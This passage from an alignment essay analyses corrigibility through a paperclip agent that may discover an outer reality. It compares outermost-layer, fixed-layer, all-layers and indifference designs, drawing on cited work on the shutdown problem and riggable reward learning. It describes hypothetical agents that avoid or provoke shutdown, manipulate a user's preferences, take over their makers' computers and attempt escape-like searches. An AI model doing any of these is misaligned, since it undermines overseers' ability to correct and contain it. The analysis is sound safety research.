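Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study this in a small model where an agent does its ordinary task unless someone presses a shutdown button, after which its utility function rewards it for shutting down. They prove that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept a loss at its task to make a press less likely. If the reward is too high, the agent will accept a loss to make a press more likely, and might deliberately do harm to convince the programmers to press the button. The agent has one of these incentives whenever it expects a press to raise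 or lower its utility.

For an agent that cares only about the outermost reality it can perceive, discovering an outer reality has the same effect as pressing the button. The agent avoids the discovery if the outer reality contains 5 paperclips, but will give something up to make it if there are 1,000. If it also suspected that its makers only show themselves when a simulation goes badly wrong, it would have a reason to make things go wrong.

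Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe the cause more generally. Their example is a child who will become whatever a parent advises. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who has learned to want that, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who has learned to want that. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose what to want by choosing whom to ask. They call a learning process like this riggable. The test is whether the agent's actions change the average of the scoring rules it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities.

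The outermost-perceivable goal fails the test because the average rule is 0.9 × V(0) + 0.1 × V(1) if the agent searches and V(0) if it doesn't. With each of the other three goals, the average is the same either way.

One of their experiments closely resembles the search example. A robot on a small grid can fetch money, worth 10 if its proper career is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its proper career is medicine. Each step subtracts 0.1. The robot knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, its goal stays an even mixture of the two careers. It learned to go straight for the money without asking, which scored ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under that mixed goal. Judged by the career its parents would have named, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

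A riggable agent may even choose an outcome that is worse by every standard it could end up with. Suppose the paperclip agent knows that its makers exist and are about to make contact, and can prevent this by giving up 40 paperclips. If it lets them through, there will be 100 paperclips in its own layer and 5 in theirs. If it stops them, there will be 60 in its own layer and none in theirs. Letting them through leaves more paperclips in both layers, but the agent counts only the outermost layer it can perceive, so letting them through scores 5 and stopping them scores 60. It therefore stops them.

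### Checking the layer as the agent goes along

We could count each paperclip when the agent makes it, rather than checking once at the end, provided it is in the outermost layer the agent can reach at that time. Paperclips already counted would keep their value if the agent later discovered a layer further out. The agent's best plan in the first example is then to make all 100 paperclips at home and search afterwards, which is worth 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 100.5. The agent no longer avoids the search, but it delays searching until it has nothing left to make at home, which could take billions of years.

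People's preferences also change, so an AI that serves them has to be judged by their preferences at a particular time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways of doing this. In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates the idea but would come to love them. If the AI's score depends on Bob's final preferences, it scores highest by converting him. Converting him also scores highest if each moment is judged by his preferences at that moment and the AI plans more than two steps ahead, because his later enjoyment outweighs his initial displeasure. They find that each of the eight either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be much use.

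The incentives have the same structure as in the paperclip case, and so do several of the possible repairs. The comparison is imperfect because Bob has a stake in what he comes to want, while no layer has one in being counted.

### Fixing the layer at the start

The simplest repair is to settle which layer counts before the agent acts, and score that layer with U = V(k(0)). An agent that starts inside a simulation then has an own-layer goal. It is indifferent to the search that loses no paperclips and refuses the one that loses 40. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes a similar distinction between agents that judge the future by their present utility function and agents that judge it by the one they will have then. An agent whose layer is fixed in advance is the first kind.

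The drawback is that the agent can never change its mind, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI started, an AI that serves his initial preferences will pull him back whenever he begins to doubt the theories. Likewise, an agent trained in a simulation and then released would keep caring about the simulated paperclips, even though most developers use simulations because they want the agent to do something useful outside.

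Such an agent might also act outside its simulation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recommends defining a test agent's goal in terms of its simulated environment, so that it has no reason to act in the real world except as a means to its goal in the simulation. Because of that exception, the agent might offer to work for the people running the test if they changed the simulation in its favour. A paperclip maximizer could take over its makers' computers to get more simulated paperclips, even if it did not value paperclips in their world.

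The agent would also have to recognise layer 0 in any new world-model it adopted, which is the translation problem that de Blanc studied.

### Counting every layer within reach

Another repair is to add up all the layers the agent can reach instead of only the outermost:

U = V(0) + V(1) + … + V(k(T)).

Discovery can now add paperclips to the total but can't remove any. The agent expects 100.5 from the free search and 160 from the costly one, just like the all-layers agent. It also avoids infinite totals as long as it can reach only finitely many layers, each with finitely many paperclips.

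But this agent can be too eager to look. Suppose the outer reality, if it exists, already contains 5,000 paperclips. An all-layers agent counts them whether it finds them or not, so they don't affect its choices. This agent counts them only if it brings their layer within reach, so a search adds an expected 500 to its score before it has bent a single piece of wire. It would give up all 100 of its own paperclips for the chance. (The original outermost-perceivable goal has this fault too.)

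Counting only paperclips the agent has made would remove the incentive. In practice, that would make it an all-layers agent, since it can hardly make paperclips in a layer it has no influence over. The designer would also have to accept that a simulated paperclip is worth as much as one in the makers' world. If released, such an agent might object to anyone switching off the simulation it came from.

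Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could have. For the paperclip agent, this would mean that a search must not lower the expected count in any layer. The rule allows the search that leaves all 100 paperclips at home and adds an expected 0.5 outside. It forbids the search that leaves 40 fewer at home, even if the agent could make a million outside. In several of the paper's own examples, the rule allows the AI only to do nothing.

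### Making the agent indifferent to discovery

A designer might want to keep the switch but stop the agent from caring about it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) collects several ways to do this by adjusting the agent's rewards. Its example is a robot at a concert that is supposed to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later earns a point for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. Without an adjustment, the robot gives everybody a wristband, because this is worth 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by how old people look.

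One method is effective disbelief, which makes an agent act as if some event Z were impossible. If R is the original reward and I_Z is 1 when Z happens and 0 when it doesn't, the new reward is

R′ = I_Z × c + (1 − I_Z) × R,

where c is any constant. Whenever Z happens the agent gets c, whatever it has done, so only the cases without Z can affect its choices. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises R and treats Z as impossible, provided that it can't change the probability of Z.

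That condition rules out the obvious choice of Z, "the agent finds an outer reality", because the agent decides whether to search. If c were 0, searching would be worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and not searching would be worth 100, so the agent would still avoid the search. "An outer reality exists" satisfies the condition. In the first example, searching and not searching are then both worth 90 + 0.1c, so the agent is indifferent. In the second, searching is worth 54 + 0.1c and not searching is worth 90 + 0.1c, so the agent doesn't search.

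The drawback is that the agent would act as if it were certain to be in base reality. It would accept a bet that gave it one extra paperclip if there were no outer reality and lost it all 100 if there were. It would not share the caution of the escaped AI in the short story, because it would ignore any chance that its makers were watching. If it became certain that it had makers, every option would be worth c, and it would have no reason to choose one over another.

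A second method, the policy counterfactual, replaces the event the agent can influence with what would have happened under a default policy. If the default is "always search", the outer layer counts if a search would have found it, whether or not the agent actually searches. This gives 90.5 and 90 in the first example and 154 and 90 in the second, the same as for the outermost-only agent. If the default is "never search", the agent gets the same scores as an own-layer agent.

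I think the first of these defaults is the most promising repair. It leaves out layers that no search could find, which was the attraction of the narrower goal, and the agent can't affect which layer counts. When Armstrong, Leike and colleagues gave their robot this kind of goal, with going to the mother as the default, it went straight for the stethoscope. But the designer has to choose the default, and the agent has to estimate what a search it never made would have found. If it decides that searching would take too many resources, its own paperclips still count for nothing if there was something to find. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that this method is no use if people want an event in the actual world to control the agent. If the makers revealed themselves in a way that the default search would have missed, the agent would keep counting its own layer.

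The third method lets the agent switch goals and compensates it for the change. At the switch, the agent receives a correction equal to the best score it could still have expected under the old goal, minus what it expects under the new one. Suppose it has just found the outer reality in the first example. It could still have expected 100 at home and now expects 5 outside, so the correction is 95 and the total is 100. Searching and not searching are both worth 100. In the second example the correction is 60 − 1,000 = −940, which leaves 60 if the agent searches and 100 if it doesn't. Until the switch it behaves like an own-layer agent, and afterwards it works for the outer layer. (Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this for a switch at a fixed time. Here the discovery triggers it, but the arithmetic is the same.)

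An agent like this has no reason to prepare for the switch. *Human Control* (2023) observes that, before any shutdown instruction, an agent compensated this way acts as if the instruction can't come. Suppose the paperclip agent owns a tool that is useless at home but would let it make 1,000 paperclips outside. It would melt the tool down for one extra paperclip if it could, because the correction makes up for whatever it loses outside. Arbital's *Utility indifference* finds a similar fault in Armstrong's original proposal: an agent that can modify itself would not keep its shutdown function. Removing the function would be disastrous if someone pressed the button, but a larger compensation would cancel out the loss.

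The agent also has no reason to protect the correction, since deleting it would not change its expected score. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest letting the agent keep a small fraction of what it expects under the new goal. With 1% in the second example, searching is worth 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 70 = 61, and the agent still declines. But if it could make a million paperclips outside, 1% would be 10,000, and searching would be worth 1,060. If the outer reality's size is unlimited, no fraction is small enough to keep the agent from searching.

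Giving the two goals fixed weights doesn't work either. Suppose the agent knows of an outer reality behind a shutter. Its score is 90% of the paperclips it expects at home if the shutter stays closed, plus 10% of those it expects outside if the shutter opens. Its factory has an even chance of making 100 paperclips or none, so the first term is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. The agent can double this by resolving to open the shutter only if the factory fails. The shutter then stays closed only when the factory has made 100 paperclips, so the first term is worth 90, although the factory is no more reliable. Arbital calls a shutter used this way an "outcome pump".

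Even exact compensation can fail. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that when an agent receives the same reward for shutting down as for carrying on, a trivial side benefit, such as another use for the button's parts, is enough to make it avoid the button. Similarly, if the paperclip agent could make one extra paperclip from the frame of the window through which it would see its makers, it would compare 101 paperclips with 100 and dismantle the window. We could raise the compensation to 101, but then its goal would give it no reason to prefer either option. Carey considers letting a human break such ties, but the agent would be indifferent so often that the human would make most of its decisions.

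*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) is more optimistic. It agrees that indifference doesn't cancel these side benefits, but proposes building the button so that interfering with it uses up a lot of resources. An agent that makes cars would then rather spend those resources on cars. The makers of a simulation could do the same with the window, but nobody could do it for an outer reality that our own makers, if we have any, never meant us to find.

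Aiming for exact indifference may be a mistake. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) keeps the requirement that an agent must not try to prevent shutdown requests, but drops the requirement that it must not cause them, since we might want an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to a catastrophe. If we likewise required only that an agent never try to avoid discovering an outer reality, its goal would not need to balance the incentives to seek and to avoid discovery exactly. The all-layers and outermost-only goals would both pass in the first example. But in the second, agents with either goal would give up 40 paperclips to search, which would look very much like an escape attempt to people testing an AI in a simulation.
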